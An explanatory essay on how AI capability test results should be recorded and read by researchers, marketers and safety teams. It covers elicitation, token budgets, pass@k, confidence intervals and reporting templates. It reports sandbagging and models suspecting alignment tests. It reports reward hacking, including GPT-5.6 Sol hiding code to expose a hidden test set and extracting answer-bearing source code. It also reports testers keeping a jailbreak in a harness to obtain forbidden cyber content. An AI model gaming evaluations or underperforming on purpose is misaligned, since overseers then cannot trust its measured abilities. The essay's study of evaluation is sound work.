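# Whether one reporting standard can serve scientific, marketing and safety claims about AI capability

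## One test result and three uses: research, marketing and safety

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can and cannot do. Researchers use these evaluations to track progress and compare methods. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators consult them when deciding whether a system is safe to release, and that firms that might adopt the system use them to see which tasks it could take over. One test can serve all of these groups, though they may disagree widely about how much evidence a claim about AI needs.

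In a hypothetical test, a laboratory gives a language model fifty programs, each with one known security flaw, and asks it to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. Ten of the programs have modern defences switched on. The model gets a command line, three attempts at each program, and a limit on how much text it may produce per attempt. It succeeds at least once on 18 programs, and on 6 of those it succeeds all three times. It fails all thirty attempts on the ten defended programs.

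A researcher writes, "In this set-up the model exploited 18 of 50 programs within three attempts." The marketing team writes, "Our model finds and exploits security flaws, so that your engineers can fix them first." The safety team writes, "The model cannot exploit defended software, and we see no capability here that should delay release."

None of the three sentences uses a made-up number. The researcher's sentence adds little to what is in the log. The marketing sentence is true if it means that the model sometimes succeeds, but a customer will probably read it as "usually", and the model failed on 32 of the 50 programs. The safety team's sentence is based entirely on those failures.

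### The terms

All three sentences make or imply a capability claim, a statement that an AI system can, cannot or usually does perform some kind of task. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin reduce such claims to the form "M is able to φ", where M is a model and φ a task, and note that even M needs to be defined. They count only the trained network as the model. They treat the procedure that picks each next word, the content filters and the hidden instructions that a company adds as background conditions of the test, though they grant that this is largely a convention. The convention matters a good deal in the invented case, because the marketing team is selling a finished product with filters and tools, while the safety team has to worry about whatever a determined user could build around the network. The two teams' sentences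 may therefore be about different things, apart from any disagreement over evidence.

The software around the network is called the harness, or scaffold. In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the term covers the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic that let a model carry out a task. Elicitation means drawing a capability out of a model, whether with a better harness or by other means. The British government's AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. According to the institute, research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold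 increase in training compute would.

An evidential record describes which system the evaluators tested, how they tested it, how much effort they made, and what succeeded and failed. A decision threshold is how strong the evidence must be before a given user will assert a claim or act on it. The burden of proof, which is separate from the threshold, determines who has to supply the evidence and what happens if nobody does. Thirty failures and no complaints are enough if the safety team may release the model unless someone shows a danger, but the same thirty failures may be far too little if the team must first show that the danger is absent.

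### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success on a task sets a lower bound on a system's capabilities, but a failure sets no upper bound, because another prompt, another harness or further training might have produced a success. Their best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in finding and exploiting software flaws, the model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error). A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new harness, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The first score reflected the limits of the original harness, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the model "cannot exploit buffer overflows".

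The model is old, but the effect persists in newer systems. OpenAI describes a cyber evaluation by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the largest budget the institute tried. OpenAI advises reporting such a score as performance under that harness and budget, and only as a lower-bound estimate of what the system can do.

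Harding and Sharadin explain the pattern using the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may still get one wrong in a badly lit room without having lost the skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists similar reasons a model might fail an item, including an unstable run, an ambiguous question and a script that misreads the answer, and treats a single failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis. A model may also refuse the task, or underperform on purpose because it recognises a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. In the invented case, the text limit may have cut the model off halfway through the harder programs. The count of thirty failures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

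Likelihood ratios give a rough measure of the asymmetry between a test that finds a harmful output and one that doesn't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Here the hypotheses are that a model can produce some harmful output and that it cannot do so under any elicitation. If the test procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds of "capable" by 1/ε, or by 100 if the procedure gives one false success in a hundred. When the behaviour is rare, a run without any success has a ratio close to 1, so it is almost no evidence either way, because a model that produces the output only under unusual conditions would have passed too.

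Even with the harness held fixed, a modest number of failures is weaker evidence of inability than it seems. Suppose the invented model had a one-in-twenty chance of breaking a defended program on each independent attempt. It would still fail thirty times in a row about one time in five. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats the question as a formal test of whether a model's true success rate is below a stated safety threshold. The paper applies this test to published evaluations and finds that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

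### When a success misleads

A completed task is conclusive evidence of a capability only if someone has checked the success, so Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they write that it "conclusively establishes" the capability. The model may have met the task or its answer in its training data, or found the answer online during the test, which evaluators call contamination. The scoring may also be faulty. OpenAI cites a case from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human would need. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

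Harding and Sharadin give a simple example in which a model is told to answer "57" to every question and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but it gives no evidence about whether the model can add. They also imagine a program that picks every word at random. It has some chance of producing any given correct answer, but hardly anyone would say it can do arithmetic.

In Kaur's terms, these are all ways for ε to be large. If a procedure reports false successes half the time, a success is worth a factor of 2 instead of 100. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) offers a rule for both problems from interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models. A positive result must pass a control before it can count towards the claim, and even then it may not be enough. A negative result supports only the words "not established". The invented test had no such control,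 so if descriptions of the fifty flaws were on the web before the model's training ended, some of the 18 successes may be recall.

A second qualification is that the asymmetry is steepest for claims about what a model could do under *any* elicitation. For claims about how often it does something, a failure to elicit the behaviour can be strong evidence. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output on one prompt in 100 with a model that does so on one in 200. Over 520 prompts the worse model should produce harmful output about five times, and a run with none is about fourteen times as likely from the better one. With rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the factor drops to 1.3. At one in 100,000, a clean run of that length is practically no evidence. Failures to elicit a behaviour can therefore support the claim that it is rare, provided that it would otherwise have shown up often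 in a test of that size and that the test prompts resemble those the model will meet in use.

### "Can", "cannot" and "usually does"

Showing that a system can do a task takes one success that survives a check, but showing that it usually does the task takes a success rate over tasks that resemble the real ones, which a handful of good runs can't provide. To that extent, it is logical to demand different evidence for these claims. In *Position* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out scientific analysis, five runs per prompt are enough to show that a pattern of error exists, but the paper's list of limitations leaves open how common the pattern is.

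The claim that a system "cannot" do something is the hardest to support. It needs either a reason to think that better elicitation would not have changed the result or a narrower wording, such as "below this rate, in this harness, at this budget". Safety teams still often need to make some form of this claim, called a rule-out claim, which states that a system lacks a capability or has it only below a stated level. The critical essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* quotes one developer that called a set of hacking exercises "effective rule-out evaluations" because a model without those skills was unlikely to attack systems on its own or to be of real help to experts. That reasoning may be sound, but it applies only if the model failed the exercises because it lacked the skills, and an under-elicited model can fail exercises it has the skills to pass.

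Some of the disagreement is about what "can" means. For Barnett and Thiergart, a single completed task is enough. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance over many questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two cut-offs on the probability of success, one near zero for tasks that are practically impossible for the model and a higher one for tasks that it solves reliably, with a wide band in between. The invented model exploited twelve of the fifty programs once or twice in three attempts. These seem to belong in that band, although three attempts are too few to say. Harding and Sharadin want reliable success before they ascribe an ability, but they note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, we may be concerned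 if the model does it in any situation. The reliability they require therefore depends on the capability.

### The proposal to separate record and threshold

One response is to decouple the evidence from the decisions based on it. Evaluators would keep a single record of the evidence from each test, the same for every audience, and researchers, marketers and safety teams would each apply their own decision threshold to it.

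The closest working example of such a shared record is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which combines information about the model, the benchmark and the test run and displays it differently to research and policy readers. A shared record is appealing partly because it can include failures. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) argues that capability claims commonly rest on positive results alone, so a buyer, auditor or regulator cannot tell whether there were no failures or nobody reported them. With a shared record, a customer who read the marketing sentence could look up the other 32 programs.

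The record may be hard to keep separate from the decision, because the intended use affects which tests are run. OpenAI recommends that evaluators choose the harness to fit the claim: the strongest credible set-up to find out what a system can do, a fixed and shared one to compare systems, and the strongest credible attack to test safeguards. A laboratory that ran the fifty programs only to compare two models may never have made the attempts needed to support the safety team's claim that a model "cannot" do something, and changing the threshold afterwards will not add them to the record.

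Some of the difference between the thresholds is justified. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) stresses that in safety work a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. A less respectable reason for the difference is that it suits the company publishing the hypothetical result, which benefits from a generous reading of the 18 successes when it sells the model and of the 30 failures when it decides to release it.

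## What a record of a capability test must contain

A score on a capability test depends on the model and on many choices the evaluators made. OpenAI wants evaluators to report the claim they set out to test, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), gives nearly the same list but adds confidence intervals and conflicts of interest. Several templates, including STREAM, turn such lists into forms. Most of the items can change the same model's score, some by a point or two and others by enough to reverse the conclusion.

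### The system under test

A record must identify a model by more than its name. Developers often keep training a model after its first preview, and each saved state of the network, or checkpoint, may perform differently under the same name. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI reports that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. The same checkpoint completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. If the evaluators had recorded only "Mythos Preview", readers could not tell which checkpoint produced these results. The record must also include the test settings. ISED calls for the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) and any instructions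 the model received along with the task.

Safeguards can lower a score without changing what the underlying model can do, so the record must list the ones that were active. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. A score measured with safeguards on is useful to a customer but may greatly understate what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI reports that AISI's testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted a jailbreak (a prompt pattern that gets a model past its safeguards) into exchanges with GPT-5.5 and kept it there after the model blocked a request. The testers obtained forbidden content across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

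A record should describe the harness, because the harness can change the result. GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness uses compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work as a run gets longer. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, switching the harness to Anthropic's Claude Code changed both the score and the cost. The record should also include how the evaluators arrived at their harness. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR picks a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs the model on a separate set of test tasks. Evaluators who tuned the harness on the test tasks themselves would probably get a higher score, but that score would be a less reliable guide to performance on new tasks.

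### The token budget

AISI found that a tenfold larger budget increased the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones by up to 59%. A model can complete many more steps without reaching the end of the attack, so this figure does not mean that 59% more attacks succeeded.

The effect of a larger token budget varies widely between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than published tests usually allow, using the same simple harness throughout. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose by a similar amount between 1 million and 10 million tokens, though the sample had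 only twelve problems and the spread was nearly as large as the gain. On HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning, a budget about 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. Readers therefore have no general correction factor to apply to a score from a small budget.

What a reader can use is the slope of the curve where the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it from the last doubling of the budget:

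g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

This gives g in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rose from 40% to 43% over the last doubling, g is about 10, and the evaluators stopped while the model was still improving quickly. The paper treats anything under 1 as a plateau. AISI tested ten models on a suite of 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were above 1 at the cap of 50 million tokens. A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes only one harness and one way of using the tokens.

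Even the measured speed of progress depends on the token budget. AISI estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before models start to fail it, and how fast that length grows. According to The Decoder, the length doubles every 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. AISI uses the lower cap because models would otherwise succeed too often for it to estimate the length reliably, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That seems a fair reason to cap the budget when measuring a trend, but a safety team that used the capped score to claim that a model lacks a capability would be relying on a limit that an attacker doesn't have.

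### The number of attempts

Suppose that every attempt at a task succeeds with the same probability p, and that no attempt affects any other. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt, it has a 64% chance of completing it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A launch chart and a safety report could each use a different one of these figures, and both would be accurate.

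OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider reporting what a success costs. On average it takes 1/p attempts to get one, which gives

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / p

Suppose each attempt costs $2 and 5% of attempts succeed, so that a success costs $40 on average. A 5% success rate would embarrass someone selling a product, but a working exploit for $40 would worry a safety team. This calculation assumes that the user can recognise a success and can keep trying after a failure, which an intruder cannot do if the first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

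Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same p, which real tests routinely violate. In the invented test, the model exploited six of the fifty programs on all three attempts and twelve on one or two. If it exploited six of those twelve once and the other six twice, it succeeded in 36 of 150 attempts, or 24%. Putting 24% into the formula gives a pass@3 of 56%, but the model exploited only 18 programs, or 36%. The successes clustered on the easy programs, where a second or third success did not raise pass@3. When tasks differ in difficulty, using an average p in the formula always overestimates pass@k. It is better to estimate pass@k for each task and then average the estimates.

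METR reports the same clustering in a real model. It runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on each run, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of these tasks.

Attempts can also depend on one another by design. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25 points when the model was told after each submission whether it was right, and 9 points without that feedback. They also compared one long run with ten short runs at the same total budget. The short runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but three of the newer models did worse with them on FrontierMath because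 its problems need sustained work. A record that lists only "ten attempts" is therefore incomplete. A reader also needs to know whether the model started afresh each time, what feedback it received after failures, and whether the token limit applied to each attempt or to all of them together.

### The scoring rule

pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which presupposes that somebody can pick out the good attempt. For an exploit this is easy, since it either runs or it doesn't. With a mathematics problem whose answer the user doesn't know, somebody has to choose, and one common method is majority voting: run the model k times and submit the most frequent answer. Charts often label the result cons@k, for consensus.

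Pass@k and majority voting can move a score in opposite directions. If a model answers a question correctly in 40% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 60%, three runs will include at least one correct answer 78% of the time, but the correct answer will win the vote only 35% of the time. With more runs, the pass@k score approaches 100% and the majority-vote score approaches zero. If the wrong answers varied widely, the correct one would usually win, and voting would raise the score well above that of a single run.

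The launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 led to a dispute over what a chart of test results should disclose. Its developer, xAI, published a chart of results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, in which two Grok 3 reasoning models scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected that the chart included the Grok models' scores on cons@64, which chooses each answer by a vote over 64 runs, but left out the corresponding score for o3-mini-high. TechCrunch reported that both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high on first attempts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though those had compared OpenAI's own models with each other. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, pointed out that outsiders didn't know how much computation each of the best scores had required. The dispute didn't depend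 on any number being false, and if every bar had been labelled with its number of runs and selection rule, the disagreement would mainly have been about which comparison mattered.

A single run can also be scored in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, which they consider closer to real use, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the models kept their correct answers, so the change of rule made no difference. If another language model marks the answers, the record has to include that model's version and instructions, as ISED recommends, and how far humans checked its marks.

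### Average success and consistency

A system that always solves the same 70 out of 100 tasks has an average success rate of 70%. So does a system that solves each of the 100 tasks in 70% of its runs. Over five independent runs per task they look very different:

| System | Average success | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 70 tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% |
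| Solves every task 70% of the time | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |

A business would often prefer a system that always fails the same thirty tasks, because it can find out which tasks those are and avoid using the system for them. A safety team would worry more about a system that fails erratically, because anyone willing to try a few times can get it to do every task on the list. The average score alone doesn't show which kind of system was tested, so the record needs a separate line for consistency.

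NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical work at the American standards institute, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. Compared with the logical arguments, the tables produced more consistent results from run to run on any single question, and a larger share of the variation was between questions.

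*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, asks evaluators to run every task several times and publish the variation for each task. The researchers used five runs per task in a study of 14 models. They found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had improved only marginally. McFadyen and colleagues, however, found newer models more reliable on five of six benchmarks.

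The disagreement may be mostly about what "reliability" means. McFadyen and colleagues define it as the share of runs in which a model finds a solution at some point, on tasks it has already solved in at least two runs. The Princeton measure combines consistency across runs, robustness to rewording and technical faults, and the model's ability to predict its own failures. A model could easily improve on one measure but not the other. The Princeton researchers also warn that when the answer key is wrong, a model that was confident and right counts as overconfident, which distorts measures of self-prediction more than it distorts accuracy.

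### Uncertainty, and what zero successes can show

ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, reproduces it. With s as the observed share, n as the number of questions and z = 1.96, the limits are

( s + z²/2n ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

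A rival with 87 correct answers has an interval from about 79% to 92%, so the four-point lead may well be luck. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real. If both models answered the same questions, comparing their results question by question is more sensitive and may detect such a difference.

The record must also state which quantity each interval estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions that could have been in it. If a model always gives the same answer to a given question and scores 83%, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%, and the range from 74% to 89% applies to the wider set. More runs per question reduce uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but beyond a certain point only more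 questions reduce uncertainty about accuracy on the wider set. Benchmark accuracy is enough to support the claim that a model "beats its rival on this benchmark", but the claim that it is "better at science" requires evidence about the wider set. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider set.

Tests of long tasks have few runs, so their confidence intervals are very wide. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 31% to 83%. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten, which gives 11% to 60%. For three of the older models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, so the evidence is thinnest at the budgets that matter most to a safety team. The shaded bands on AISI's chart show the lowest and highest run, so they tend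 to widen as runs are added, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs for the task, and reports the task length at which that chance is 50%. Placing the curve requires failures as well as successes. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and that the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes David Rein of METR, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

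A test with no successes has an observed success rate of 0%, but the true rate could be higher. Its 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n for n attempts, which statisticians call the rule of three and derive by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p. For 60 attempts without a success, the bound is about 5%. If the true rate were 5%, 20 further attempts would include at least one success 64% of the time, and 60 further attempts would do so 95% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but "no success in 60 attempts" does not rule out a capability that a moderately patient user would find in an afternoon. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, the evaluators would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

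Clustered attempts raise the upper limit. The invented model failed all thirty attempts on defended software, which gives an upper limit of 10% by the rule of three. But those attempts were three each at ten programs. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the program, as it did for GPT-5 on two-thirds of METR's mid-length tasks, there are effectively only ten observations. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 then gives an upper limit of about 26% on the share of defended programs the model could exploit. To lower that limit, the safety team would need to test more programs, because extra attempts at the same ten would add little.

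### Failures and successes sorted by cause

All of these calculations count each run as a success or a failure, whatever the cause. Suppose the invented model refused to work on eight of its 32 failed programs, and another four could not run because a file was missing. The success rate is 36% of all fifty programs, 39% without the broken ones, and 47% without the refusals as well. A customer should count refusals as failures, since the product does not do the job. A safety team has to exclude them because a jailbreak might remove them, but the team then has to guess how the model would have done on those eight programs. Both can use the same record if it gives the numbers of refusals and broken tasks. OpenAI asks for the number of refusals and considers broken tasks common enough that evaluators should check for them every time.

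How a run ended is easy to log and often informative. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, about a third of the runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, used up the whole token budget when the models had no feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 2% did, and nearly all the other runs stopped because the model kept repeating its answer. More tokens might well have helped some of the TerminalBench runs succeed, but they would probably have done little for a model that had settled on a wrong answer.

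Deliberate underperformance is harder to record because it looks like inability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that a high score might lead to retraining or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these cases, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison cases. The scores are reassuring, but less than they would be if the model had suspected nothing.

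Cheating inflates scores, and METR has the best-documented cases. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Such a review roughly halved the estimate for GPT-5.4. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test set. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

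METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways. Its standard method, which counts the cheating runs as failures, gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The interval is so wide because several of the informative long tasks then have no data.

Each way of scoring the cheating runs has a flaw. A run in which the model cheated is poor evidence that it could not have done the work honestly, so 11.3 hours may underestimate its ability. Giving those runs full credit would measure skill at breaking tests, which might interest a cyber-safety team but which the tasks were not built to measure. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so another evaluator using the same tasks with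 a different prompt might have got a different spread. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead based its judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend.

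## Proposals for a common record

METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had published only one, few readers would have guessed how much depended on the scoring of the cheating runs. Several groups have proposed standard forms or guidance so that readers depend less on how forthcoming an evaluator is. Some propose recording only the facts of the test. Others would also ask developers to state what they concluded and which results would have changed their minds, which adds a decision threshold to the record.

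### STREAM, a form for safety reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for the model reports, or system cards, that developers publish alongside new models. The first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though the team thinks it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. It is meant for outsiders who want to check a developer's safety claims, and for developers who want to know what those outsiders need. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

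| Group | Criteria | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test bears on, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and how people or models graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out the model's full ability |
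| Model performance | 3 | Summary scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How humans did on the same test, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time available for review, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so around twenty will apply to most tests. For example, a report describes human graders or an automated grader, and a multiple-choice test needs neither.

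The four middle groups cover the same kind of facts about tests that OpenAI and ISED want, but in more detail. OpenAI once turned ProtocolQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, into an open-ended test to make it harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but a reader who assumed that OpenAI had used the public version would misjudge the score. STREAM requires the report to point out such changes and to give the time and tools that human participants had. For full credit, the report must also say how the organisers motivated them. Experts who didn't try hard would set a low baseline, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

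The criteria on threat relevance and interpretation require more than facts about the test. For each test, the developer must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, it must also give and justify the score ranges and say whether it chose them before running the test. In the standard's worked example, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting will be strong evidence against expert-level skill. Science undergraduates score 60% on this test, which is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence of the skill, and the developer would have to test further.

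In this example the developer learns more from a failure than from a success, the reverse of the usual pattern, because the test is easy. Suppose that 95% of models with expert skill would score at least 60%, and that 40% of models without it would too. A low score then divides the odds that the model has the skill by 12 (0.60/0.05), while a high score multiplies them by only about 2.4 (0.95/0.40). The result depends heavily on good elicitation. If a clumsy set-up made 25% of the skilled models score below 60%, and nothing else changed, a low score would divide the odds by only 2.4 (0.60/0.25).

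Another of the standard's worked examples shows the same difficulty. An imaginary model averages 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also has higher limits and the evaluators keep the best of five runs. The 60% line comes from a different invented test, but if it applied here, the developer could rule out the capability in the first two set-ups and not in the third. A rule-out score is therefore incomplete unless the developer says which set-up it applies to.

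McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state in the report what evidence would have falsified their overall conclusion. In their example, an imaginary developer sends five conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing. If the model meets three of them, it moves up a risk tier. One condition is that the model raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Another is that red-teamers (people who attack the safeguards on purpose) get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. A developer that registers nothing in advance can still get full credit if it discloses this.

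The remaining interpretation criteria cover the circumstances of the decision. The report must include a forecast of how much the model might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, and also over the next 12 to 24 months if the developer releases the model's weights. It must also record how long the responsible staff had to consider the results before release and whether anyone on the team disagreed with the conclusion.

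STREAM puts a decision into the record, but the developer chooses the threshold. A report could earn full marks with a threshold that most biologists would reject, because the standard grades only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe. A reader who disagrees with the developer's threshold can apply a different one to the test facts in the same report. This is close to what decoupling requires, as long as the report clearly separates the facts from the developer's interpretation of them.

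STREAM would be an awkward common form for other users, though. A report scores 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and McCaslin and colleagues consider it sufficient for outside scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all of them. A university group that tests a model has no deployment date or release decision to explain, so it could report an excellent test in full and still have no sensible answer to some of the questions.

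### Evaluation Cards: one record, two views

STREAM counts only information that appears in the model report itself, even if the missing details are in a paper that the report cites. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, instead use software to collect what developers, leaderboards and independent evaluators have already published, join it to descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and mark what is missing. This does not require anyone to fill in a new form. Reuel and colleagues derived the list of fields from 52 papers on evaluation practice, and refined the platform through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff (ten people according to the paper's abstract, twelve according to the main text).

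The software files each score under five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark itself, a subset of its questions, and the scoring rule. A claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems, can then be traced to a particular 500-problem version, a subset within it, and accuracy as the measure. This would have helped with the chart in the Grok 3 dispute. Single-attempt scores and votes over 64 runs have different scoring rules, so the software would have filed them separately and prevented anyone from comparing them by accident.

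Each card has four signals. The first shows whether the published settings are enough to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the software checks only for the temperature and token limit. For an agent, it also checks for the harness, the plan and the limits on the run. The second signal gives the share of 28 documentation fields that are filled in for the benchmark (the match with STREAM's 28 criteria is a coincidence). The third shows who reported the score, and the fourth shows whether scores from different set-ups or reporters disagree.

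Readers can view a card in research mode or summary mode, and both use the same records. If the settings for a run are missing, research mode lists the missing fields by name, while summary mode shows a plain sentence explaining that the documentation does not cover how the testers prompted the model. Summary mode also includes a short note on what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Summary mode is the default because the policy staff interviewed had little time to piece results together from technical detail.

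This proposal comes closest to decoupling. Reuel and colleagues assign no letter grades, pass marks or rankings for completeness, and leave readers to decide whether a gap matters. A regulator and a researcher who disagree about a result can at least be sure they are discussing the same result.

The record still includes a few judgements. The clearest is the comparability flag, which appears when two scores differ by more than 5%, whatever the size of the test. Suppose two evaluators each run the same benchmark once on a model that has an 83% chance of answering any given question correctly. With 100 questions, their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about 30% of the time by chance. With 2,000 questions, this will almost never happen. The flag is therefore much stronger evidence of a real difference between the evaluations when the test is long. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge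 that the threshold ignores sampling variation, and adjusting it for the number of questions would be an easy improvement.

A harder problem is that a card can contain only what somebody has published. Nearly all the results that Reuel and colleagues collected lack at least one of the settings needed to rerun the test. The cards also leave out most decisions that evaluators make, such as pilot runs and changes during testing, because these are rarely published. A safety team that wants to rule out a capability needs this information because it shows how hard the testers tried.

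### Every Eval Ever, which supplies the data

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared file format and public database that supply the run data for Evaluation Cards. Each file covers one test run and has five blocks: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores, and optionally the individual questions with the model's answers. For an agent, the last block can hold the full sequence of tool calls. The invented laboratory could file all 150 of its attempts at the fifty programs, and a reader could look for the refusals and the runs that hit the text limit.

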